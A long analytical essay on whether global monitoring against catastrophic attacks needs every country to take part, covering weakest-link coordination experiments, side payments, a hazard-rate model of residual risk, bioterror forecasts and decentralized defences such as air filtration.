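The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the threshold separately, while the summation rule required the group's total to reach a threshold ten times as high. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens each, or 150 in total. Others knew only that it lay between 10 and 20 each, or 100 and 200 in total. Everyone played once without communicating, then again in a new group after making non-binding pledges. The table shows the average chance of reaching the threshold.

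| | Weakest-link, no pledges | Weakest-link, pledges | Summation, no pledges | Summation, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | 30% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Uncertain threshold | 2% | 15% | 37% | 50% |

When the students knew the threshold and could make pledges, the weakest-link rule produced the best result. Making the threshold uncertain, even within a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens, cut the success rate from 90 to 46 per cent, although the average contribution hardly changed. Under the summation rule, generous players could make up for those who gave little, and uncertainty had no significant effect.

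A few players caused most of the losses. With the wide range, 5 per cent of the weakest-link players contributed nothing. At that rate, a group of ten has a 60 per cent chance of including no such player, while a group of 190 has a chance of about 1 in 17,000. The pledges may also have worked unusually well. Carlsson and colleagues found that players largely kept their word, whereas in an earlier summation experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, people contributed only about half of what they had promised. The players in that earlier experiment had gone through five practice rounds, in which they may have learned how unreliable promises were.

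The experiments are good at isolating causes, and they show that people who all want the same outcome can fail to reach it, especially in large groups. They don't show how likely governments are to succeed, because the players were students with small sums at stake. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and try again after a failure, which should make agreement easier. But there are nearly 200 of them, and they differ far more than the players in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, who all had the same tokens and payoffs. In the earlier experiment, van Huyck and colleagues could also tell players the true minimum after every round. Nobody can do the same for the world's monitoring systems, and a government running a bad one would have reason to hide it. The experiments also can't show whether monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, because the researchers chose that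 rule themselves.

### Countries that cannot afford to join

Now suppose that contributing costs country B 2.5 instead of 1, perhaps because it has few trained inspectors and no reliable records. B would lose 0.5 by joining even if A were certain to join. Assuring B that A will join can't solve this, and threats won't give B the inspectors it lacks. But A gains 1 if B takes part, so A could give B 0.6 and still gain 0.4, while B would gain 0.1. A might pay B's government directly or supply equipment and training.

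When there are several rich countries, someone has to decide which of them pays. If five of them would each gain 1, any one would be willing to pay the 0.6 alone but would prefer that another did. Free riding, which the weakest-link rule had removed among the contributors, therefore returns among the donors. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, remark that aid in kind basically turns a weakest-link problem into a summation problem. On Anarchia, the rich islanders would be building the poor man's dyke for him, and its height would depend on the sum of their efforts.

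Donors can also attach conditions that make their aid useless for preventing an attack. WATHI's *Lessons for global cooperation from the covid 19 pandemic* describes criticism of the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which could not begin lending until a relatively high number of people had died.

Caparrós and Finus mainly ask which agreements would last if no one could force a country to stay. In their model, each country would choose a certain level of effort if it were sure all the others would match it. No country will exceed the lowest of these levels on its own. Countries first decide whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then choose the effort that maximizes their total gain, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

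Identical countries need no agreement, because they all prefer the same level of effort. This result assumes that they settle on the best equilibrium, which the students in Van Huyck's experiments failed to do. Caparrós and Finus later acknowledged in *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020) that experiments do not support the assumption.

When countries differ and make no payments to one another, every agreement that would raise protection is unstable, because it has to include the country with the lowest preferred level, and that country is better off outside. But if members can pay one another, at least one stable agreement always exists that raises protection and leaves no country worse off, and in some cases it includes every country.

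In one example, four countries have equal costs, and their benefits from protection are in the ratio 4 : 5 : 5 : 10. An agreement among the first three is unstable, but an agreement among all four is stable. The fourth country would lose about 2.5 if it left, while the gains the other three could make by leaving total about 1.2, so the fourth can afford to pay them to stay. This reverses the usual pattern under the summation rule, where stable agreements tend to be small.

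Payments work best when one country wants protection much more than the rest, rather than several wanting it moderately more, and no country wants it far less. Agreement is hardest when a single country wants far less monitoring than all the others, but an agreement would also achieve a great deal in that case.

### Countries that object to monitoring

Bostrom imagines a state that refuses surveillance on privacy grounds. Suppose that joining would bring this state a benefit of 2, but that monitoring would cost it 1 in money and its citizens would value their lost privacy at 5. It would then lose 4 by joining. If only one other country would gain, and by only 1, no payment could leave both better off, and forcing the reluctant state to join would do more harm than good by the countries' own valuations. If nine others would each gain 1, they could together offer it more than 4. But a government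 that regards privacy as a right may refuse to sell it, and its constitution may forbid the sale.

The remaining options are sanctions and force. A penalty above 4 would make refusal the worse choice for this country. In *Dissecting the Role of Unilateral and Tie Punishment*, Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2017) worked out how heavily a central authority must punish the lowest contributor to make everyone contribute fully, and their experiments generally supported the theory. But states have no such authority above them. Countries that impose sanctions lose trade, so each would prefer that others impose them, and nobody could safely coerce a nuclear power.

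Even successful coercion might not produce good monitoring. A government that joined under threat would still run its own police, and it could let them do the job badly. If the lowest effort decides the result, grudging compliance is nearly as bad as refusal. To be sure the monitoring was done well, the other countries would have to supervise it closely or carry it out themselves in that country, which is a much larger demand than a signature on a treaty.

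A country deciding whether to join would compare its privacy with the reduction in risk that its own participation would bring. That reduction is the whole benefit of monitoring if step 6 is true, but it is much smaller if other countries' monitoring already removes most of the danger. In the second case, refusal is easier to defend against a supporter of compulsion who might object that no sane country would value its privacy above the survival of civilization.

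### Countries that can name their price

A country may also refuse to join because its consent is valuable. Suppose ten countries would each gain 1 from a complete system, and the system is worthless without all ten. Any one of them could demand most of the other nine's gains in return for joining. This is the holdout problem, which also arises when a landowner refuses to sell the last plot on a railway's route. If two countries each demand nearly all of the total gain of 10, no division can satisfy both.

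In Caparrós and Finus's scheme, each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of any remaining surplus. The shares can reflect bargaining power and don't affect whether the agreement is stable. The model takes the shares as given, but real negotiations could break down over them. Payments also give countries a reason to lie. Arce and Sandler note that when countries differ, they may misstate their preferences to manipulate the arrangement. A country that would join without payment can claim that it is poor or that it values privacy highly, and donors may find it hard to tell whether it is sincere.

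The others could refuse to give in to a holdout, since a country that carries out its threat also loses its own gain of 1. The threat is more believable from a country that cares little about the protection, or from one that expects many later negotiations and wants a reputation for stubbornness. Compulsion would take away a holdout's bargaining power, but forcing an unwilling state is difficult.

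A holdout's bargaining power also depends on whether step 6 is true. In the earlier example, monitoring in every country but one cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 4 per cent. If the other countries were willing to carry on without the last one, it could charge them only for removing the remaining 4 percentage points. If step 6 were true, it could charge them for removing all 40.

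## The chance of catastrophe when monitoring is incomplete

The fall from 40 to 4 per cent was an example. The risk a gap leaves depends on how often attacks would succeed without monitoring, how many attackers the monitors catch, and how many move to the gap. A short formula combines these quantities and shows when step 6 would hold, that is, when one gap would leave the risk as high as it would be with no monitoring anywhere.

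### A formula for the remaining risk

Let L be the hazard rate without monitoring, which is the expected number of successful catastrophic attacks per year. It leaves out attempts that would fail anyway because the attackers blundered or lost interest. Four more quantities describe the monitoring and the attackers' response to it:

- c is coverage, the share of these attacks that people would prepare in monitored countries if nobody moved.
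- d is the interception rate, the share of attacks prepared under monitoring that the monitors stop.
- m is the share of attackers in monitored countries who relocate to the gap.
- s is a relocated attacker's chance of success, compared with the same attacker's chance at home without monitoring. If s is 0.5, moving halves the chance.

Suppose 1,000 attacks would succeed if nobody monitored, and let c be 0.95, d 0.99, m 0.3 and s 0.5. Fifty of the attacks come from the gap and still succeed. The other 950 start in monitored countries. The attackers behind 285 of these move to the gap, and about 142 of their attacks still succeed. The attackers behind the other 665 stay where they are, and the monitors miss about 7 of their attacks. In all, about 199 of the 1,000 attacks succeed.

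The general formula adds up the same three groups. Attackers who were in the gap from the start contribute 1 − c, those who move there contribute cms, and those who stay at home and escape the monitors contribute c(1 − m)(1 − d). So:

remaining rate = L[(1 − c) + c(ms + (1 − m)(1 − d))]

The chance of at least one successful attack over T years is then 1 − exp(−rate × T). If the rate is 0.01 a year, the chance of getting through one year safely is about 99 per cent. The chance of getting through 50 years is about 0.99 to the power of 50, or 61 per cent, which leaves a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. The exponential is the same calculation with the years divided into ever shorter periods. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that attackers act independently.

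L depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how likely each is to do it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilization would last once biotechnology gave thousands or millions of people the power to end it. If each capable person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year, a thousand such people would give an L of 0.01, or one success a century on average. A million would give an L of 10, or one success about every five weeks.

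### One success a century

This example uses an L of 0.01, coverage of 95 per cent, an interception rate of 99 per cent and a period of 50 years. With no monitoring, the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. If no attackers relocate, monitoring reduces it to 3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the attackers in monitored countries move to unmonitored ones, and moving halves their chance of success, it is 9.5 per cent. If all of them move and their chance of success does not fall, it stays at 39 per cent, as it must under step 6.

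Both parts of that last condition matter. If every attacker moved but had half the chance of success in the gap, the risk would be 23 per cent. An attacker who moves may lose a good laboratory, a trusted colleague or a year of work, and that could lower the chance of success enough to make monitoring elsewhere worthwhile, even if the monitors never caught anyone.

When nobody relocates, monitoring every other country cuts the rate of successful attacks by 94 per cent. About 84 per cent of the remaining risk comes from the unmonitored country, although only 5 per cent of the attackers are there. If a catastrophe did happen, investigators would probably trace it to that country, and the public might wrongly conclude that monitoring everywhere else had been pointless.

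*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) contains a similar but more detailed example from nuclear security. Bunn assumed two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30 per cent chance per year of trying to get a bomb or the material for one, whether by raiding a site, recruiting an insider, buying on the black market or asking a government. He gave each attempt a 5.6 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. These figures give a risk of 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over a decade.

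Bunn writes that the most poorly guarded sites dominate the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and to succeed there. This resembles the weakest-link rule, but in his calculation better security lowers the risk even though some sites would still be easier to rob than others. He supposes that it halves the chance that a theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases 40 per cent less likely to succeed and discourages a fifth of the attempts. The ten-year risk then falls to 14 per cent.

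In another of Bunn's examples, counterterrorism eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed. He gives the resulting ten-year risk as 9.4 per cent, but it should be about 15 per cent. He seems to have applied the 40 per cent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent instead of the 5.6 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The policy therefore roughly halves the risk, rather than reducing it by a factor of three as Bunn calculates.

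Bunn makes clear that all his inputs are guesses, and the disaster he considers is the loss of one city. He also warns that terrorists may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. In the formula above, this would lower d even if no one moved to a gap. But he also expects groups to make fewer attempts when their prospects are poor, which would lower L. Varian finds a more extreme version of this effect in a model with one attacker and one defender. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up altogether. The apocalyptic residual would accept very high costs, but even they might not attempt a plan that had almost no chance of working.

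### How large L might be

Experts put the yearly chance of a much smaller disaster at around 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives forecasts for 2028 from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

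*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what might happen if AI made another 10 per cent of people with science degrees able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is almost a thousand times that toll, so an L of 0.01 is probably too high for a global catastrophe with present technology. A future weapon could raise L far above 0.01.

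The experts in the first study also thought incomplete safeguards would help a great deal. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent in a world where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They expected it to fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their most advanced models' weights private and made their safeguards hard to bypass, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts evidently did not think that gaps in screening outside major economies would make it useless. But they judged the measures together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement they attributed to screening, and their estimates are opinions about a situation none of them had seen.

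### When attacks would succeed every few weeks

If L is 10, the first successful attack would come after about five weeks on average. Civilization would not survive long enough for ten to occur in a year. Monitoring 95 per cent of attackers, with no relocation, lengthens the average wait to 1.7 years, but catastrophe within 50 years is still practically certain. The table compares this case with two lower values of L, using an interception rate of 99 per cent throughout.

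| Successes per year without monitoring (L) | 50-year risk with no monitoring | 95% coverage, nobody relocates | 95% coverage, 30% relocate with half the chance of success | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 3% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 95% | 14% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Incomplete monitoring can therefore become worthless by two separate routes, relocation by every attacker at no cost and very frequent attempts.

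Only the first of these routes makes a strong case for universal coverage. If L is 0.01 and everyone relocates without difficulty, monitoring all countries but one leaves the risk at 39 per cent, and adding the last country reduces it to 0.5 per cent. All the benefit comes from adding the last country, as the weakest-link rule implies. If L is 10, adding the last country reduces the risk only to 99.3 per cent, because monitors who miss one attack in a hundred still miss one every ten years. Universal coverage would help much in that case only if the monitors were also far more reliable.

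The case for universal coverage when few attackers relocate is strongest in the middle row. Its L of 0.3 means an average wait of a little over three years, which roughly matches the few years that Bostrom gives civilization under moderately easy bio-doom. With a 5 per cent gap and no relocation, the 50-year risk is 59 per cent, which hardly anyone would accept. Closing the gap would reduce it to 14 per cent, so governments would have excellent reasons to want the last country to join. But monitoring the other countries is still valuable without it, because it raises humanity's chance of lasting 50 years from almost zero to 41 per cent.

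### Why the last country can still matter more

When L is low and few attackers relocate, monitoring reduces risk much as it would under the summation rule. Catching an attacker reduces the risk by a similar amount wherever the police catch him. With an L of 0.01 and no relocation, raising coverage from 0 to 1 per cent reduces the 50-year risk by 0.30 percentage points, and raising it from 99 to 100 per cent reduces the risk by 0.49 points. Under the strict weakest-link rule, raising coverage from 0 to 1 per cent would not reduce the risk at all.

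At an L of 0.3, the first percentage point of coverage makes no noticeable difference to the 50-year risk, while the last reduces it by about 12 points. Each point still reduces the expected number of successful attacks by the same amount. But preventing one of 15 expected successes barely changes the chance that at least one will happen, whereas even a small reduction lowers that chance substantially when the expected number is already a fraction of one.

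Varian separates combined effort from the probability that results from it. Efforts can follow the summation rule while the probability of catastrophe stays close to 100 per cent until coverage is nearly complete. An observer who looked only at the probability might easily mistake this for a weakest-link problem. That mistake would lead to bad policy, because a country that monitors its own territory brings the world closer to the point where the risk begins to fall.

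### What a delay is worth

When attacks are frequent, the 50-year risk leaves out much of the benefit of monitoring. If monitoring lengthens the average wait for a catastrophe from five weeks to 1.7 years, everyone gains about a year and a half. For eight billion people, that is more than 12 billion years of life if the attack would have killed everybody. Bostrom notes that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to come later, when they and their loved ones might no longer be alive.

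A delay is worth much more if something could end the danger in the meantime. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technology and may close when people develop an affordable defence. In that case, the relevant probability is that of surviving until the defence is ready.

Suppose L is 10 and a defence will be ready in one year. Without monitoring, the chance of surviving until then is about 1 in 22,000. With 95 per cent coverage and no relocation, the chance is 55 per cent. So monitoring that looked worthless over 50 years would save civilization more often than not. But the chance would drop to 5 per cent if the defence took five years, and to 0.3 per cent if it took ten.

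With an L of 0.3, incomplete monitoring could protect people during a much longer wait for the defence. If the wait were ten years, their chance of surviving would be 5 per cent without monitoring and 84 per cent with 95 per cent coverage. Even if 30 per cent of attackers relocated and kept half their chance of success, people would still have a 55 per cent chance of surviving with that coverage.

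Bostrom argues that delaying a dangerous invention by only a month could matter if the technology created a significant risk every month until people had effective defences. He also expects some black balls to be so difficult to use at first, perhaps for several years, that only specialists in certain laboratories could use them. Screening those specialists could give governments time to prepare for when anybody could use the technology. Incomplete monitoring suits a small group of potential attackers in known workplaces, provided the laboratories are in countries that do the screening.

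Countries could also use the time to extend the monitoring itself. Bostrom argues that international agreements can take decades and that an advanced surveillance system would take many years to build, while some vulnerabilities might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore argues for building the capacity early. This is also a reason to begin with willing countries, since their monitoring may give the others time to join.

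Delay is less useful if the danger keeps growing. Suppose that L rises tenfold every ten years as the technology becomes cheaper and easier to use. Coverage of 95 per cent, with no relocation, cuts the rate of attacks by a factor of about 17. After roughly 12 years, attacks would be as frequent with monitoring as they would have been at the start without it. If no defence were ever possible, even a low, constant rate of attacks would eventually produce a catastrophe. This is also true under universal monitoring, unless it intercepts every attack.

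### When nobody knows how many attackers are needed

The formula treats every successful attack as a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for the effect of halving the apocalyptic residual allows for uncertainty about how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. He treats it as roughly equally likely that a future technology would let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

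If the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall in each of k tenfold bands, halving the residual removes 0.30/k of the risk, because a halving spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of a band. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people today, so k is log₁₀ 8,000, or 3.9. Halving their number would then remove 7.7 per cent of the risk, which is close to the middle of Bostrom's range. He does not set out this calculation, but the agreement suggests that he had something like it in mind.

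The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Suppose at first that the monitors catch everyone outside the gap and that nobody relocates. Coverage of 90 per cent reduces the number of attackers from 8,000 to 800, which removes one band, or about 26 per cent of the original risk. Coverage of 99 per cent leaves 80 attackers and coverage of 99.9 per cent leaves 8, and each step removes another 26 per cent. In general, each tenfold reduction of the gap removes 1/k of the original risk. The last country to join has no special importance here, whereas under step 6 none of these reductions would lower the risk until it joined.

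Still, covering the last country can remove a far larger share of the risk than its share of the attackers. If it held 5 per cent of them, covering all the other countries would leave 400 attackers and remove a third of the risk. Catching those 400 would remove the other two thirds, because going from 400 attackers to none is a larger proportional reduction than going from 8,000 to 400.

The gap makes less difference if monitors miss one attacker in a hundred. About 476 attackers would then escape if the last 5 per cent were left unmonitored, and 80 if it were covered. Covering the first 95 per cent would remove 31 per cent of the risk, and covering the last 5 per cent would remove another 20 per cent. A negotiator should therefore be willing to offer the last country a good deal, but not tell the others that their monitoring is useless unless that country joins.

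Even someone certain that one attacker is enough would probably be uncertain about L. If they thought L was equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold bands from 0.001 to 10, the average 50-year risk would be 73 per cent with no monitoring, 43 per cent with 95 per cent coverage and no relocation, and 24 per cent with full coverage. In the worst band, incomplete monitoring would barely reduce the risk over 50 years. But they would not know they were in that band, and by giving up on monitoring they would lose the large benefit it might bring in the others.

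The weak point in both calculations is the assumption that each band is equally likely. Bostrom says only that people should "arguably" use a fairly uniform distribution. Someone with good evidence that a particular weapon needed only one attacker, and that attempts would be very frequent, should use that evidence instead. Only evidence about real attackers can settle how many people are likely to attack and how willing they would be to move.

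### One person who means well

The phrase "one is enough" also appears in a separate argument about people who mean no harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which everybody cares about the common good and any member can act alone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

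A larger group is more likely to include somebody who badly overestimates the benefits of acting. Suppose each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakenly considers a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

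The arithmetic resembles that of the hazard-rate model, but well-meaning people may respond to reasons that would not move a mass murderer. In 1974, many American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations would be less ready to act alone and might instead share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. None of this would stop someone who wanted to cause a pandemic. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who mean well, so it cannot support the premise that some people would attempt a catastrophic attack.

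The curse also depends on people following their own first impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a person's choice matters only if nobody else would act. A scientist considering publication should therefore assume that all the others have decided against it and ask why. She may conclude that they know something she has missed. In one example, 15 people each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether publication would be good. If publication would be harmful and each person followed their own judgement, the chance that somebody published would be 99 per cent. If they all reasoned about the others in this way, it would be about 43 per cent. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

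Bostrom and colleagues themselves question the principle of conformity, because people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now consider progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that such cases may be easier to remember than unilateral actions that ended badly, like Thomas Austin's release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859.

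The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when everyone has to take part and one member's mistaken refusal can block a good project. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. Universal monitoring would need the same unanimity if governments could join only by consent. Suppose its benefits were so clear that each government had only a 1 in 740 chance of mistakenly judging it harmful. If 190 governments judged independently, there would still be a 23 per cent chance that at least one refused in good faith. Discussion between governments should lower that figure, but a system that could work with one government missing would not have to rely on discussion to secure unanimity.

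## Whether one successful attack can reach everyone

The hazard-rate formula counts every successful attack as a global catastrophe, but few weapons could cause one. To satisfy premises 1 and 3, a weapon would need three properties. One successful attack must be enough to reach the threshold for catastrophe, which Bostrom puts at about 1.2 billion deaths. The harm must spread across borders from a local start without further work by the attackers. And defences used after the release must be unable to keep the harm below that threshold.

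A danger can have one of these properties without the others. Smallpox spreads, for example, but people have contained it. In 1971 it broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The authorities locked down the city and vaccinated its people, and the outbreak ended after ten cases and three deaths. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, the biologist Esvelt (2026) says researchers later linked the outbreak to a test of smallpox as an airborne weapon on an island in the Aral Sea.

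Greenhouse gases affect everyone wherever people emit them, but no small group emits enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom would tolerate a few violators in "worse global warming", a severe version of climate change in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. If everyone in a country with 5 per cent of the world's people were allowed to take it and did, while every other country enforced a ban, they would be only a tenth of the number needed for a disaster.

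### Which weapons spread by themselves

The table compares five kinds of weapon with severe climate change.

| Danger | How the harm grows | Could one success be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | Attackers must deliver it to each target | Only if it starts a nuclear war |
| Transmissible engineered pathogen | It spreads by itself | Yes, if it is deadly enough and defences fail |
| Non-transmissible agent | Attackers must deliver it to each target | No |
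| Cyberattack on shared software | It spreads by itself or through a shared update | Only if vital services fail worldwide for a long time |
| Autonomous drones | Attackers must deliver them to each target | Only with an enormous fleet |
| Severe climate change | It accumulates from many people's actions | No |

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people. If each bomb killed 100,000, attackers would need 12,000 of them to reach the threshold. Bostrom notes that even if one person could easily build a hydrogen bomb, taking hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very difficult. One bomb could do far more harm if a government mistook it for a rival's attack and retaliated. But governments could reduce that danger with hotlines and slower launch procedures, without monitoring private citizens.

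People who inhale anthrax spores do not infect others. Anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. A large release over a city could kill far more, but only among the people exposed to the spores, and antibiotics could save many of them.

Drones have the same limitation. To kill a billion people with small drones, attackers might need about a billion of them and would have to get them into other countries. Bostrom mentions vast swarms of killer drones among the weapons that states might have an incentive to use. A small group could perhaps hijack drones that other people had built, but then the cyberattack would be the weapon that crossed borders.

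With all these weapons, total harm is roughly the number of successful attacks multiplied by the harm each one does. Monitoring that stops 94 of every 100 attacks therefore prevents about 94 per cent of the deaths, even if the other six attacks all come from the gap in coverage.

A cyberattack can cross borders much faster. In June 2017, attackers put the NotPetya malware into an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion in damage. But it did hardly any harm to people's health. To kill enough people to meet Bostrom's threshold, an attack would have to cut off power, water or food in much of the world and keep engineers from restoring them for weeks or months.

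A transmissible pathogen comes closest to having all three properties. Epidemiologists describe its spread by the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, and about 3.5 billion in the twentieth round, assuming there are always enough people left to infect. COVID-19 reached every inhabited continent, but it caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, roughly an eightieth of the number in Bostrom's threshold. To reach the threshold, a pathogen would have to kill a much larger share of the people it infected.

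### How fast a pandemic response can act

To contain an outbreak, defenders have to bring R below 1. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and the total is the initial number of infections divided by 1 − R. If an attack infects 1,000 people, about 10,000 catch the disease in all when R is 0.9, and about 2,000 when R is 0.5. A modest improvement in defence that moves R from just above 1 to below 1 can therefore turn what would have been a worldwide pandemic into a local disaster.

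The time available to respond depends on how fast infections double. If they doubled every three days, one case would grow to more than eight million, or one person in a thousand, after 69 days. Ten more doublings would bring the total to eight billion a month later. This calculation exaggerates the last stage, when few people are left to infect, but it shows how little time health agencies would have if they noticed the disease only on day 69. If infections doubled every two weeks, the same ten doublings would take 20 weeks.

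The 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, has tested how fast the world can respond to a disease for which no licensed vaccine existed. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports of cases to the World Health Organization. In the West African epidemic of 2014–16, it took 138 days. Researchers gave the first trial volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case.

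This was much faster than before, but it did not contain the outbreak. By 13 September there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. By late August CEPI was funding a fifth candidate vaccine, and its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) described the outbreak as the fastest-growing and second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

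An airborne disease could spread much faster than Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with bodily fluids. If cases doubled every three days, about 100 million people would have been infected by day 80, when only the first volunteers had received the Ebola vaccine. Britain approved the first COVID-19 vaccine to complete large trials about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccines would probably arrive too late to contain a fast pandemic, but they could still save many lives in a slower one, or among people who had avoided infection.

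### Defences that work before anyone identifies the pathogen

Masks and air filters can start working before anyone knows what the pathogen is. A good reusable respirator lets in about one particle in a hundred. If it also filters exhaled air, two people who both wear one will pass about 10,000 times fewer particles between them. At $50 each, respirators for 40 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. But people take them off to eat and sleep, and they won't put them on unless somebody has noticed the outbreak.

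Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work even when nobody suspects an infection. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that better air might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4. He suggests a further factor of 3 from quick tests that prompt people to quarantine, and 1.5 from strengthening the immune system in the airways. These multiply to 18, and he puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times.

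These are Buterin's guesses, not trial results. He says the combination would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. In a population with no immunity, each measles case infects about 12 to 18 others, so a tenfold reduction would leave R between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. Stopping it would take about an 18-fold reduction. For a disease with an R of 3, better air alone would lower R to 0.75, but only if it worked everywhere people infect one another. If half of infections happened in homes without filters, R would be about 1.9.

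Border measures can delay a pandemic's arrival. While infections abroad are doubling every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days, so a country that stops 90 per cent of infected travellers will let in the same number about ten days later than it otherwise would. Stopping 99 per cent gives a delay of about twenty days. A country that quarantines nearly everyone who enters may do much better. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and recorded only 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of that year, though few countries are as remote.

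Defences of this kind can protect a country even if the attackers prepared the release in a gap in coverage and other countries never installed the defences, like the wall down the middle of Brooks's island. Suppose a pathogen infects 80 per cent of people in undefended countries and kills half of those it infects, while defended countries suffer only small clusters of cases. It would kill 1.2 billion people only if more than about 37 per cent of the world's population lived in undefended countries. Protecting the other 63 per cent would be a huge undertaking, but it would not require every government to join.

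### Patching shared software

A software fix can reach the whole world faster than a vaccine because copying it costs almost nothing, but each organisation still has to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited two months later, yet the attack hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Within hours, a researcher slowed it sharply by registering a web address that the malware checked before spreading, which protected people who had never installed the fix.

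Some shared flaws take much longer to fix because the weakness is in the encryption itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on 3 December that American security agencies and a group of large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The warning followed recent advances in breaking codes. Organisations everywhere may have to replace their encryption, but each one that does so protects its own data without waiting for the slowest country.

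Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* argues that cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers could find and fix the flaws before releasing their programs. Buterin expects bugs to remain in less critical software and where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts, and part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool. Even if he is right about new programs, hospitals and power companies may keep running old ones for years.

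### Buterin's alternative to universal surveillance

Buterin has built a political programme around such defences. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It resembles Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin adds the condition that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

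In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already common, pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath, and hospitals can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. If those people neither caught nor passed on the disease, R would fall to 40 per cent of its earlier value, so the disease would die out only if the air filters had already brought R below 2.5. In the story, the disease is gone two months later.

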